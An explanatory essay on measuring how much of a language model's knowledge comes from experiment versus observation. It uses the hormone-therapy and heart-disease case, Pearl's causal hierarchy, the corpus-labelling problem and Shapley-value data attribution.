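# Measuring how much of a language model's knowledge comes from experiment and how much from observation

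## Observation, experiment and the training of a language model

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It learns about the world from an enormous body of writing. Some of that writing records what people saw happen, and some reports experiments, in which somebody changed one thing on purpose and noted what followed. Late in training, the model may also act for itself, for instance by running a program, and learn from the result. It is an open question whether anyone can say how much of a model's knowledge comes from observation and how much from experiment. The question matters because the two can contradict each other. One of the best-known contradictions concerns hormone replacement therapy and heart disease.

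### Hormone therapy and heart disease

Estrogen relieves the symptoms of menopause, and by the early 1990s many doctors hoped it also protected the heart. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* puts prescriptions in the United States at 13.6 million in 1982 and 31.7 million in 1992. Some of the most influential evidence came from the Nurses' Health Study, which enrolled 121,700 nurses in 1976 and sent them a questionnaire every two years. The nurses decided for themselves whether to take hormones, and the researchers recorded their choices and who fell ill.

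Grodstein, Stampfer and colleagues (1996), in *Postmenopausal estrogen and progestin use and the risk of cardiovascular disease*, reported on 59,337 of these women. Those who took estrogen with a progestin, a second hormone, had a relative risk of major coronary disease of 0.39, meaning that they developed it at 39 percent of the rate of women who took no hormones. With more women and more cases, *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy and Primary Prevention* (Grodstein, Manson and colleagues, 2000) gave a more precise estimate for the combined therapy that was closer to 1, at 0.64, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.49 to 0.85.

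The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, then ran the experiment. Its investigators randomly assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79, 8,506 to a daily tablet of estrogen plus progestin and 8,102 to a placebo. They stopped the trial in 2002, after an average of 5.2 years, because breast cancers had crossed a preset limit and the overall balance of risks and benefits pointed to harm. Rossouw, Anderson, Prentice and colleagues (2002) reported in *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* that the hazard ratio (similar to a relative risk) for coronary heart disease was 1.29, with 37 cases per 10,000 women per year on hormones against 30 on placebo. Manson, Hsia and colleagues (2003) gave the final count in *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease*, which lowered the ratio to 1.24, with the excess most apparent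 in the first year.

The confidence interval around the final figure, adjusted for the investigators' repeated looks at the data, runs from 0.97 to 1.60, so the trial leaves some doubt that the tablet harms the heart. But it makes the protection suggested by the nurses' data very unlikely, since their figure of 0.64 lies well below the interval.

The nurses' data came close to the trial's result for stroke under the combined therapy. Grodstein and colleagues had reported a relative risk of 1.45 in 2000, and the trial found 1.41. The trial also found 26 percent more breast cancer, which was consistent with earlier observational estimates. But the same cohort and method had given a wrong estimate for heart attacks, and a reader in 2001 could not tell from the published intervals which estimate was right.

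### What confounding did

A confounder is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate whether or not one affects the other. Women who chose to take hormones differed from women who did not, and some of the differences protect the heart. In the 2000 analysis, current users of any hormone had a relative risk of 0.54 after adjustment for age alone. Adjusting for smoking, weight and other known risk factors raised it to 0.61, largely because users were leaner and smoked less, and adding diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise raised it to 0.64. These adjustments brought the estimate closer to 1, which would mean no effect, but left it well below that.

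Grodstein and colleagues concluded that confounding by lifestyle probably did not explain the result, because all the women were nurses with access to health care and the estimate hardly changed within more uniform subgroups. This argument was reasonable, but it could only cover differences that the questionnaires had captured or the subgroups had evened out. Their listed adjustments include no measure of income or social position. A review of the literature up to December 2000 reported no association between hormone therapy and coronary disease in observational studies that did adjust for socioeconomic status, along with lifestyle.

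Confounding probably explains only part of the gap, though textbooks sometimes present it as the full explanation. *Core Concepts in Pharmacoepidemiology* gives another commonly cited reason: the cohort studies compared years on hormones with years off them, whereas a trial compares women who start hormones with women who do not. The cohort comparison can easily miss an early rise in risk, and the nurses' researchers acknowledged that they learned little about the first months of use from questionnaires sent every two years. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy*, which covers 26 trials and 47 observational studies, also notes that the women in the trials were older and had more underlying disease. Most women in the Women's Health Initiative began therapy long after menopause, and according to *Menopausal Hormone Therapy and Cardiovascular Risk*,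 later subgroup analyses led to a "timing hypothesis" that younger women may face a different balance of risks. Even in this case, where specialists have had access to the raw data for decades, they still disagree about how much each cause contributed to the gap.

Data like the nurses' answers are *observational evidence*, which is recorded without anyone setting the variable whose effect is in question. The trial produced *interventional evidence*, which records what happened after someone deliberately set that variable. The class a piece of data belongs to is its *evidence type*.

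### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation that keeps the two apart. It starts from a structural causal model, a set of equations stating how each variable is produced by its causes and by chance. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025), give the formal definition, which has four parts: the variables V inside the model, the background variables U that outside factors determine, a function for each variable in V that fixes its value from other variables, and a probability distribution over U. A bare version of the hormone case needs three equations, with Z for a woman's social circumstances, X for taking hormones and Y for heart disease:

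Z = f(U₁)
X = g(Z, U₂)
Y = h(X, Z, U₃)

A woman's circumstances (Z) affect both whether she takes hormones and the health of her heart, so Z is a confounder. The expression do(X = 1) means replacing the second equation with X = 1 and leaving the other two unchanged. A randomized trial does something close to this in practice, because a random draw, rather than Z, determines who gets the tablet. P(Y | X = 1) is the share of heart disease among women who happen to take hormones, and P(Y | do(X = 1)) is the share there would be if everyone took them.

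Observation and experiment can give opposite results. In an invented example, half of 20,000 women live in good circumstances and half in poor ones, and hormones raise the risk of heart disease by 30 percent in both groups.

| | Take hormones | Do not take hormones |
|---|---|---|
| Good circumstances | 8,000 women, 104 cases (1.3%) | 2,000 women, 20 cases (1.0%) |
| Poor circumstances | 2,000 women, 104 cases (5.2%) | 8,000 women, 320 cases (4.0%) |
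| All | 10,000 women, 208 cases (2.08%) | 10,000 women, 340 cases (3.40%) |

An observer who sees only the bottom row divides 2.08 by 3.40, gets 0.61, and reports that hormones cut heart disease by 39 percent. Now give hormones to all 20,000. The groups yield 130 and 520 cases, or 3.25 percent. Give them to nobody and the figures are 100 and 400, or 2.5 percent. The ratio is 1.3, and the hormones do harm. In symbols:

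P(Y | X = x) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z | X = x)

P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) · P(Z = z)

Both sums run over the values z and differ only in their weights. The observer averages over the circumstances of the women who chose x, while the experimenter averages over those of all women. The example needs a strong confounder to produce its result, with a fourfold difference in risk and uptake of 80 percent versus 20 percent, which is one more reason to suspect that the real discrepancy had several causes.

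Pearl sorts questions about cause into three levels. Questions of *association* are about how one variable is related to another, such as how common heart disease is among women who take hormones. Questions of *intervention* are about what would happen if we set a variable, such as how common heart disease would be if doctors gave hormones to everyone. *Counterfactual* questions are about how an actual case would have gone under different conditions, such as whether a woman who took hormones and had a heart attack would have had it without them. The causal hierarchy theorem, which Plečko and colleagues restate, says that without causal assumptions, knowledge of associations does not fully determine the answers at the other two levels. For example, the bottom row of the table fits a world in which hormones are harmful and circumstances hide the harm, but it fits equally well a world without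 any Z in which hormones are protective.

Observational evidence can support interventional knowledge when it is combined with the right assumptions. Somebody who knows that Z is the only confounder, and who has the full table, can work out the effect of the intervention from observational data alone, as in the calculation above. The level of question that can be answered therefore depends on the assumptions as well as the type of evidence.

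### How a language model is trained

Developers first cut text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In *pretraining* the model receives a stretch of text from a large corpus and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Over the whole corpus this drives down the quantity

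L(θ) = − Σ log p_θ(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}),

where θ stands for the weights and x_t for the token at position t.

Suppose the corpus contains both the 1996 abstract from the nurses' study and the 2002 abstract from the trial. Each adds terms of the same form to the sum. No term records that the women in the nurses' study chose their pills, while those in the trial were assigned theirs at random. If the model comes to weigh the two abstracts differently, it does so because the trial's abstract contains words like "randomized" and "placebo", and because a quarter of a century of later writing explains why the trial overturned the cohort study's finding.

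In the next stage, *post-training*, developers first train the model on demonstrations, which are worked examples of good answers, using the same next-token objective. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces an output, the output is scored, and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. The score may come from people's preferences between answers or from an automatic check. A model with tools can issue a command, read the result and continue. If it changes one line of a program and reruns a failing test, it produces its own interventional evidence, because it has set a variable and seen what happened.

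What enters the weights at this stage is narrower than it may seem. In the basic form of the method each update is proportional to

R · Σ ∇ log p_θ(a_t | everything so far),

where R is the score and a_t are the tokens that the model itself wrote. The test's printout belongs to "everything so far". Training does not push the model to predict it. It pushes the model to repeat actions that paid off after printouts like that one.

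A second distinction, easily confused with evidence type, is between *passive learning*, which uses data that others produced, and *active learning*, which uses data produced by the learner's own actions. Pretraining is entirely passive, but its corpus includes reports of a great many experiments. Whether a written report of a trial still counts as interventional evidence for a model that only reads it is disputed. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, remark that the vast majority of a language model's learning happens in the passive phase, though the growth of reinforcement learning since then may have made this less true.

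### Knowledge in the weights and knowledge in the prompt

When a model is asked whether estrogen plus progestin prevents heart disease and is given no documents, its answer comes from its weights. If the prompt includes the abstract of the 2002 trial, the model can answer correctly even if its training data contained nothing about hormones, because the prompt supplies the fact and training supplies the ability to read the abstract. The same is true of a page the model finds by searching the web during a conversation. Both the abstract and the page are part of the model's *context*, the text available to it while it answers, and they do not change its weights.

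An experiment by Lampinen and colleagues separates what an agent learns by observation during training from what it learns by experiment at test time. They built small artificial systems of five variables, A to E, with new causal links among them in each episode. An expert program first set each variable in turn to see which others changed, then used what it had found to push a chosen variable as high as possible. The researchers trained an agent only to imitate records of this expert. D never influenced E in the training records, but it was a main influence on E in the test. The agent still came close to the best possible score, provided that it could intervene at test time. It could not have stored the link from D to E in its weights, because no such link existed in training. The weights held a method for finding causal links, which the agent used to find this one within the episode.

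To trace what a model learned in training, researchers have to keep evidence out of the prompt and decide whether a learned method of experimenting counts as knowledge alongside learned facts. An agent like this one acquired its method passively, from records of someone else's interventions.

### The question, and why anyone asks it

Can we measure how much of a language model's knowledge comes from observation and how much from experiment? Lampinen and colleagues quote sceptics who hold that language models "simply recite the causal knowledge embedded in the data". If they are even partly right, a model's causal claims are only as good as the evidence behind the sentences it learned from, and knowing what that evidence was would help users decide how far to trust those claims.

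A language model trained only on text written before 1998 would have had many cohort studies of hormone use after menopause to draw on, but no large trial of its effect on heart disease. If asked, the model could well have said that hormones protect the heart and raise the risk of breast cancer. It would have been wrong about the heart and right about breast cancer, but it might have stated both in the same tone.

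Training on a corpus full of observational data also does not guarantee that a model has learned even the associations. Plečko and colleagues asked models questions whose answers they could check against ten large datasets on the American population, covering topics including health, work, education and crime. The best model fell 83 points short of the optimal score. The models dated from early 2025, and the test covered population statistics, not causes. Still, if a model has the associations wrong, correct causal assumptions will not fix its predictions about interventions.

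Current language models were trained on text about the Women's Health Initiative, a trial whose results can correct those of cohort studies on hormone therapy. For many other questions, about diets, school policies or the long-term effects of a drug, nobody has run a trial, but a model will usually answer anyway. The answer may rest on confounded observation, on sound observation combined with good assumptions, or on an analogy with experiments on something else. Training data attribution, which estimates how a model's output depends on its training examples, seems the natural way to find out which. If it cannot show how much comes from experiment and how much from observation, it matters whether that is because the shares cannot be measured even in principle, because measuring them is too expensive, or because developers keep their training data private.

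## Which training data carry experimental evidence

Dividing a model's knowledge between observation and experiment requires first sorting its training data the same way. Evidence can be observational or interventional, and learning can be passive or active. Either distinction can vary without the other, so there are four combinations, though people who sort training data often treat the two distinctions as one.

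| | Observational: nobody set the variable | Interventional: somebody set the variable |
|---|---|---|
| **Passive:** others produced the data | A survey, such as the nurses' questionnaires | A trial report, or a forum thread in which a programmer changes one line and posts the new output |
| **Active:** the learner's own actions produced the data | An agent that chooses which records to open or where to point a camera, but only watches | A model that edits a program and reruns the test during reinforcement learning |

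An agent that chooses what to observe but never intervenes is easy to overlook. Suppose it could open the files of the 20,000 women in the invented hormone example in any order, and the files listed only hormone use and heart disease. It would be learning actively, but it would still conclude that hormones cut heart disease by 39 percent, because choosing which files to open doesn't remove the confounding.

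For sorting data, "set" has to mean that whoever fixed X did so without regard to the other causes of Y. The trial's random draw meets this definition because the women's circumstances had no influence on it. In everyday speech, the nurses who chose to take hormones and the doctors who prescribed them also set the variable, but the nurses' circumstances influenced that decision.

A single document can also contain both experimental and observational evidence. The Women's Health Initiative assigned tablets at random but did not assign smoking, so a comparison of smokers with non-smokers among the same women is observational, even if it appears in the same report as the trial's main result.

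### Is text observational?

Researchers disagree about whether a language model can get interventional evidence from reading, and Pearl has taken more than one position. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he argued that answering a question at one level of his causal hierarchy requires information from that level or a higher one. For example, a shop can't tell from its sales records what would happen if it doubled its prices, because past price rises may have happened under different market conditions. Pearl wrote that interventional quantities "cannot be inferred from passive observations alone, regardless of how big the data". He concluded that deep learning stays at the level of association, whatever objective it optimizes. In Quanta Magazine's *To Build Truly Intelligent Machines, Teach Them Cause and Effect* (2018), he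 called deep learning curve fitting.

The phrase "passive observations" merges the distinction between observational and experimental data with the question of who collected the data. The causal hierarchy theorem depends on the data being observational, regardless of who collected them. Someone who only reads the 2002 trial report is passive but still has an estimate of an intervention's effect.

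Pearl later accepted something close to this. Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, asked him whether machine learning was still on the first level, as the two of them had claimed in a book five years earlier. Pearl answered that ChatGPT had made him reconsider, because he had not allowed for training text that itself contains causal information. He said the restrictions "do not hold anymore because the data is text". In an interview with The Peterman Post, he said instead that language models do not violate the restrictions, because they read conclusions doctors have already drawn, not patient records. This second wording seems more exact, because the theorem is about purely observational data without causal assumptions, which does not describe a corpus full of trial reports and textbooks. A commenter on the forum post *At 87, Pearl is still able to change his mind* similarly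 thought that Pearl had kept his framework and reinterpreted machine learning to fit it.

*What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) still takes the older position, describing the restriction of current systems to association as "a documented architectural feature". But under the theorem, the restriction comes from the data and does not depend on architecture. *Probabilistic Modelling is Sufficient for Causal Inference* (2025) makes the related point that Pearl's remarks on systems that work in "statistical mode" make sense if "statistical" means "observational". It argues that ordinary probability can express causal questions.

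To see how, add a column F to the records of the hormone example, stating whether each woman chose for herself or got her treatment by random draw. Then

P(Y | X = 1, F = drawn) = P(Y | do(X = 1)),

and the left side is an ordinary conditional probability that a curve-fitting program can learn. Among women who chose, it would find the misleading ratio of 0.61, and among women whose treatment came from a draw, the true ratio of 1.3. Now delete the column. If 98 percent of the records come from women who chose and 2 percent from the draw, with half of each group on hormones, the pooled ratio is 0.62. The experiment is in the data, but it makes almost no difference to what the program learns.

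A text corpus has no column F to mark which data come from interventions, but words like "randomized" provide much of the same information. A model may be able to learn causal relations even without such words. Lampinen and colleagues cite work by Faria and colleagues in which a deep learning system inferred causal relations from data that included interventions but didn't identify them.

### Causal parrots

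Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Parrots*, agree that text offers a way around the theorem, but they think poorly of models that rely on it. A researcher can infer from thermometer readings on many mountains that altitude lowers temperature, while a reader of Wikipedia can get the same conclusion from one sentence. *Causal Parrots* suggests that only the researcher understands this in the usual sense.

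Their formal version uses two structural causal models. M₁ describes some part of the world, and M₂ is *meta* with respect to M₁ if the observational distribution of M₂ contains the answers to interventional questions about M₁. They illustrate this with a real correlation (r = 0.791) between how much chocolate a country eats and how many Nobel laureates it has per head. National wealth could explain the correlation. In a simplified M₁, three fair coins are flipped for each country. A country eats a lot of chocolate if its wealth and chocolate coins both come up heads, and it has many laureates if its wealth and prize coins both do. Half of the countries that eat a lot of chocolate therefore have many laureates. If every country were made to eat a lot of chocolate, the share would be a quarter, the same as among all countries without the intervention, because chocolate has no effect on laureates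 in this model.

Data on chocolate and prizes alone are not enough to determine which of these two numbers answers the interventional question. Observing M₂ is enough, because its one variable is a diagram of the causes in M₁. The diagram has arrows from wealth to chocolate and from wealth to prizes, but none between chocolate and prizes. Someone who only observes the diagram can therefore learn that chocolate has no effect on prizes and that the answer is a quarter.

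Zečević and colleagues conjecture that a language model answers a causal question correctly only because the fact was in its training text and repeating it minimized the training loss. To prove this, they would need to identify the process that put the causal facts into the text, show that those facts are the answers that minimize the training loss, and show that models give those answers. They call the first two steps "arguably infeasible or at least fiendishly difficult to validate" and test only the last.

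"Infeasible" covers different obstacles for different models. Meta published the weights of OPT, one of the models in the study, and trained it partly on The Pile, a public collection of text with over 6 GiB of Wikipedia. Searching such a corpus for a causal statement, and computing how well the statement fits the model's training objective, would be laborious but possible. Outsiders can't do this for GPT-4, another model in the study, because they have neither its corpus nor its weights.

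The test results fit the conjecture less well than the paper's title suggests. One test had 20 questions of the kind "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", with chains of up to ten variables. GPT-3 got 45 percent right and GPT-4 got all of them, although GPT-4 may have been trained on the questions, since an earlier version of the paper was online. A smaller test is stronger evidence against the conjecture because it used invented words such as "Quab" and "Blaong", and training text is unlikely to have stated what a Quab causes. GPT-4 answered all six questions correctly and GPT-3 answered none correctly. Six questions are very few, and GPT-4 could have been repeating the general rule that causes chain together. But if the conjecture counts that as repetition, it claims only that the model learned to reason about causes from text, which hardly anyone disputes.

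The parrot argument does not help determine how much of a model's knowledge comes from experiment and how much from observation, because a model that only recites may be reciting a trial, a cohort study or a rumour. Zečević and colleagues make part of this point when they note that nothing guarantees the truth of a model's training texts.

### The argument from causal confusion

Another argument is that scaling up training on a fixed dataset will not teach a model about causes. A model trained on records of people's clothes and purchases, but not the weather, will learn to predict ice cream purchases accurately from shorts. Its predictions would fail if someone used them to make decisions, because giving people shorts does not make them buy ice cream. More records would not fix this, even if they came from many cities, because the strength of the link depends on how sunny each city is, which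 the records don't include.

The argument is correct for records like these, and the hormone example has the same structure. For a text corpus, the argument also requires that writers leave out the confounder. They often do, but many explain that people wear shorts and buy ice cream because it is hot. A model trained on both kinds of text can learn the misleading correlation together with its explanation, and finding out which of the two guides a particular answer requires testing.

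The argument is stronger for a model's own output. Writing a sentence is an action, but when the model continues, it treats that sentence like any other text, as evidence of what the author knew. In Pearl's notation, it conditions on X = x when it should use do(X = x). A wrong guess early in an answer can therefore make further errors more likely.

Lampinen and colleagues accept that passive observational data reveal only correlations. But their agent imitated records of an expert setting variables, so it learned passively from interventional evidence. This supports the principle that a trial report is still interventional evidence for someone who only reads it. Random assignment in the 1990s broke the link between the women's circumstances and the tablets they were given, and copying the hazard ratio into an abstract does not restore that link.

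Journals and newspapers publish some results more readily than others, so the trials reported in a corpus are not a random sample of the trials people ran. Each report can still be sound interventional evidence about its own drug, but the number of favourable reports is a confounded measure of how good the drug is.

### Sentences without evidence, and other hard cases

"Smoking causes lung cancer" and "Estrogen plus progestin does not protect the heart" are both causal claims, but a reader cannot tell from the wording that only the second rests on a trial. Nobody has randomly assigned people to decades of smoking, and the evidence for the first claim comes largely from cohort studies and comparisons of patients with healthy people, supported by laboratory work.

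Such sentences need a separate class, which could be called *asserted causal claims*, for statements about what causes what that do not report the data behind them. Pearl told The Peterman Post about something similar, "assumptions-laden world models authored by you and me". These claims also play a different role in reasoning because they can supply assumptions that observational data lack, such as the assumption in the hormone example that circumstances are the only confounder.

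The extra class is needed because it may not be possible to trace every assertion back to its source. Tracing is slow but possible for a medical textbook with references, while a remark on a web page that coffee keeps people awake may have no source to find.

Meta-analyses raise a different problem because they can combine trials with observational studies. The systematic review of hormone therapy covers both, and where it reports them separately, a labeller can label them separately. If an analyst pools trials and cohort studies into a single average, that average has no single type. The analyst can still state exactly what fraction of the weight came from trials, because the weight of each study is known, whereas a language model comes with no such list of weights for its training data.

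In a natural experiment, something other than a researcher does the randomizing. In 1969 the United States government drew birth dates by lot to decide which young men to call up first for the Vietnam War, and economists later used the lottery to study the effects of military service. Officials set the order of call-up without regard to anyone's circumstances, so the data are interventional with respect to that order, whatever the officials' reasons. The data are not interventional with respect to actual service, because some men volunteered and others avoided the draft. If a river happens to flood one bank and not the other, the data are observational because nobody set which bank would flood. Such data may still be as informative as a mediocre trial, since the type of evidence does not determine its quality.

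Whether code carries experimental evidence depends on what the page includes. A listing with its printed output is a small experiment on the input, since somebody chose the input and ran the program. It contains no evidence about what any particular line does. That would require test results from before and after an edit to that line, with nothing else changed.

Fiction describes many interventions that never took place. If a character in a detective novel poisons the tea and the narrator describes the effects, the passage is at most an asserted claim about poison, because nobody collected any evidence. A classifier that relies on wording could easily mistake it for interventional evidence. Text written by another model poses a similar problem. A log of tests the model really ran is interventional evidence for whoever reads it, but an invented log can look exactly the same.

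### Running an experiment and reading about one

A learner that chooses its own experiments may learn a different amount from one that is simply given the same data. Geng, Arumugam and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable AI Scientists?*, studied this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. They asked it to work out the hidden rules of three kinds of "black box": short programs that process lists of numbers, formal languages (rules for which strings of letters are allowed, such as some As followed by equally many Bs), and an economic formula that determines which of two baskets of goods a buyer prefers. GPT-4o received either up to 100 ready-made examples or ten examples followed by up to 50 rounds of its own queries.

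When given only ready-made examples, GPT-4o stopped improving after about ten, while a Bayesian learner, a program that weighs a defined set of hypotheses by how well each fits the data, kept improving. GPT-4o also kept improving once it could ask its own questions. To test whether those questions simply produced better data, the researchers gave the same data to other learners. The Bayesian learner did not always benefit. GPT-4o itself did worse when it read the results than when it had asked the questions. GPT-4o's results helped Llama-3.3-70B, a Meta model, about as much as ready-made examples did, or slightly more, but always less than asking its own questions.

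The study calls the ready-made examples "observations", which is misleading when sorting evidence. For the programs and the economic formula, the researchers' software drew the inputs at random and recorded the outputs. That is an experiment, so both conditions supplied interventional evidence, and the comparison is between passive and active learning. Only the formal-language task had examples that the box produced without anyone setting an input. In that task, the queries also gave GPT-4o strings that the rule forbids, which the examples never contained.

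The gain may also not have come from choosing the experiments, because when GPT-4o read the results passively, it did not see the written analysis that accompanied the original queries. Letting the model analyse its data between queries raised its score from 43.4 to 50.8 on programs and from 24.1 to 34.7 on formal languages. The study is also only indirect evidence about training, since the model learned entirely in the prompt, with its weights fixed.

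Still, a learner plausibly learns more from its own experiments, because it can aim them at whatever it is unsure about, while published experiments were designed to answer other people's questions. Of the 20 failures the researchers examined on the economic formula, 16 came from overlooking information in the examples. On the programs, 17 of 20 came from needlessly complicated theories, which a well-chosen test can disprove.

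Pearl is more cautious about the benefits of acting. He told Mackenzie that reinforcement learning gets a machine to "level one and three-fourths", because a machine that has tried two actions separately cannot infer the effect of doing both, or of a third it has not tried. But the same limit applies to experiments a learner reads about. Without further assumptions, separate trials of estrogen and aspirin do not show what the two do together.

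So the amount of interventional text in a corpus is at best a rough guide to how much a model has learned from experiments, though researchers who have the corpus could measure that amount.

### Labelling a corpus

A labeller could take one passage at a time and first ask whether it relates a possible cause X to an outcome Y, discarding the many passages that do not. The labeller would then ask whether the passage reports data or only makes an assertion and, if it reports data, whether somebody set X without regard to the other causes of Y. This procedure would classify the nurses' study as observational, the debugging thread as interventional and the textbook sentence as an asserted claim.

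Two careful teams could label the same page differently if they hold different views of causality. *Challenges and Opportunities in Causality Analysis Using Large Language Models* (Zadrozny, 2025) describes several views that are relevant to how people extract causal statements from text, including common-sense ideas, Aristotle's four causes and Pearl's hierarchy. The teams would also have to decide whether to count documents, passages or tokens, since a long trial report counts for more by tokens than by documents.

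No team can read billions of pages, so a classifier would have to label most of them, and its errors matter a great deal when the target class is rare. In an invented example, 2 percent of a million documents, or 20,000, are interventional. The classifier correctly flags 90 percent of the interventional documents (its sensitivity) and correctly passes over 97 percent of the others (its specificity).

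| | Interventional | Other | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18,000 | 29,400 | 47,400 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 950,600 | 952,600 |
| All | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 18,000 of the 47,400 flagged documents, or 38 percent, are truly interventional. The classifier also puts the interventional share at 4.74 percent, more than twice the real figure. If its error rates are known, a standard formula corrects this:

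true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.0474 − 0.03) / 0.87 = 0.02.

However, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the specificity. Suppose the researchers believe that the specificity is 97 percent when it is really 96. The classifier then flags 5.72 percent of the documents, and the formula returns 3.1 percent. If the specificity is really 98 percent, the formula returns 0.9 percent. An error of one percentage point in the specificity therefore changes the estimate by about 1.1 points in either direction, which is more than half of the true share. To estimate the specificity to within 0.2 points with 95 percent confidence, the researchers would have to check about 28,000 non-interventional documents by hand.

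Researchers who only want to estimate the share of interventional documents would do better to skip the classifier and label a random sample by hand. If they found 200 interventional documents in a sample of 10,000, the 95 percent interval would run from about 1.7 to 2.3 percent, assuming the labellers made no mistakes. Researchers could afford to do this for a public corpus, but only the developer could do it for a private one. They need the classifier when they want to find the interventional documents, for instance to remove them and train a second model without them. At the error rates above, 62 percent of the documents they removed would not be interventional, and a tenth of the interventional documents would remain in the corpus.

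## What a share of knowledge could mean

The share of a model's knowledge that comes from experiment can mean several different quantities, so even a perfectly labelled corpus would not be enough to measure it. To define these quantities, let O be the observational part of the corpus and I the interventional part, and let v(S) be the score a model gets on a fixed set of questions after training on the sources in S. The two sources give four scores, v(none), v(O), v(I) and v(both).

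### Three ways to calculate the share

In an invented example, a model trained on neither observational nor interventional text answers none of 100 questions correctly, so v(none) = 0. Training on observational text alone gives v(O) = 0.6, on interventional text alone v(I) = 0.7, and on both v(both) = 0.8.

One way to measure what experiments contributed is to remove I and see how far the score falls. The loss is v(both) − v(O) = 0.2, or 25 percent of the final score. A second way is to train on I alone, which yields 0.7, or 87.5 percent. A third is the Shapley value, which averages what a source adds over every possible order of adding the sources. I adds 0.7 if it comes first and 0.2 if it comes after O, so its Shapley value is 0.45, or 56 percent.

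Now suppose that each source is useless without the other, so that v(O) = v(I) = 0 while v(both) is still 0.8. *The Shapley Value*, a set of lecture slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, uses a case like this to show why a group cannot pay each member what it would lose without them. Because every member is essential, each would be paid the group's full earnings, and the payments would add up to more than the group has earned.

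| | Overlapping sources: share of I | Overlapping sources: share of O | Complementary sources: share of I | Complementary sources: share of O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on removal | 25% | 12.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Score alone | 87.5% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Shapley value | 56.25% | 43.75% | 50% | 50% |

All the disagreement between the measures comes from a single number, the interaction between the sources:

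s = v(both) − v(O) − v(I) + v(none)

For either source, the loss on removal equals the gain from that source alone plus s, and the Shapley value equals that same gain plus s/2. In the first example s is −0.5, and in the second it is +0.8. If s were zero, all three measures would give the same share.

### Redundancy and complementarity

A negative s means the sources are largely *redundant*. Both the cohort studies and the Women's Health Initiative trial found more breast cancer among women on combined hormone therapy, so a model trained without one of these sources could still learn this from the other. Removing one source at a time would suggest that neither mattered.

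A positive s means the sources are largely *complementary*. Suppose someone asks how many extra cases of heart disease the combined tablet would cause each year in a particular country. The trial's ratio of 1.24, taken at face value, gives the direction and relative size of the effect, but the country's base rate has to come from a survey. If the base rate is 50 cases per 10,000 women, the answer is 12 extra cases per 10,000. A model also learns much of the vocabulary it needs to understand a trial report from observational text.

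A real corpus will contain both redundancy and complementarity, and s measures only the balance between them. Suppose extra data never cause a model to lose a correct answer. The scores in the first example then fit a set of questions in which 20 require I, 10 require O and 50 can be learned from either. They fit a second set equally well, in which 10 require I, 60 can be learned from either and 10 require both. The Shapley share of I is 56 percent for both sets, but researchers could tell the sets apart by comparing the four models question by question.

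*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives a similar example with three data owners. In one version, each owner holds a different third of the useful data. In the other, two owners each hold a copy of the same two thirds, and the last owner holds the rest. Every owner has a Shapley value of 1/3 in both versions, although in the second the group could lose one of the copies without losing any useful data. The paper also proves that, without assumptions about the scores, someone who knows only the Shapley values can do no better than guess which of two subsets of the data would train the better model.

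### What singles out the Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in the early 1950s for games in which players cooperate and then divide the proceeds. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, and Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, applied it to machine learning, with pieces of training data as the players and the model's score as the proceeds. For n sources, the value of source i is

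φ_i = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where the sum runs over every set S of the other sources, including the empty set. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the sources in S come before i.

The Shapley value is the only rule that meets four axioms. A source that never changes the score gets nothing (*null player*). Two sources that always add the same amount get the same value (*symmetry*). If the score is the sum of two other scores, each source's value is the sum of its values for those two (*additivity*). The values add up to the whole gain from training (*efficiency*). Additivity compares different games, and a researcher has only one, but *Uniqueness of the Shapley Value* (Neyman, 1989) shows that it is enough to apply the axioms to games built from the subgames of that one.

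Ghorbani and Zou list only the first three conditions and state that these determine the formula up to a constant, and that the loss on removal does not satisfy them. This is wrong as worded, because the loss on removal satisfies all three, and so does the score a source achieves alone. *Beta Shapley* (2021) makes the general point that the weights are not unique without efficiency. With two sources, any weighted average of the loss on removal and the gain alone meets the first three conditions, so the share of I in the first example could be anything from 25 to 87.5 percent. Efficiency requires equal weights, because otherwise the shares of O and I would not always add up to 100 percent.

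### Objections to the axioms

Efficiency is also the most disputed axiom, as *Data Banzhaf* (2022) notes. *Beta Shapley* calls it inessential in machine learning, because finding bad data only requires ranking the examples. It is easier to defend here, since anyone who asks for a share presumably wants parts that add up to a whole. But efficiency then requires dividing the credit for questions the model could have learned to answer from either source. Under symmetry, each source gets half, which is a convention rather than a finding about the model. It would be more accurate to say that either source would have been enough.

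Symmetry makes the Shapley share depend on how finely one divides the sources. Suppose a researcher splits O into surveys and cohort studies, and each teaches everything that O taught. The Shapley share of I then falls from 56 to 46 percent, although the corpus and the model are the same. The other two measures for I don't change. This is a practical problem because adding the separate class for asserted causal claims could change the share of I even if the model would lose no knowledge without those claims.

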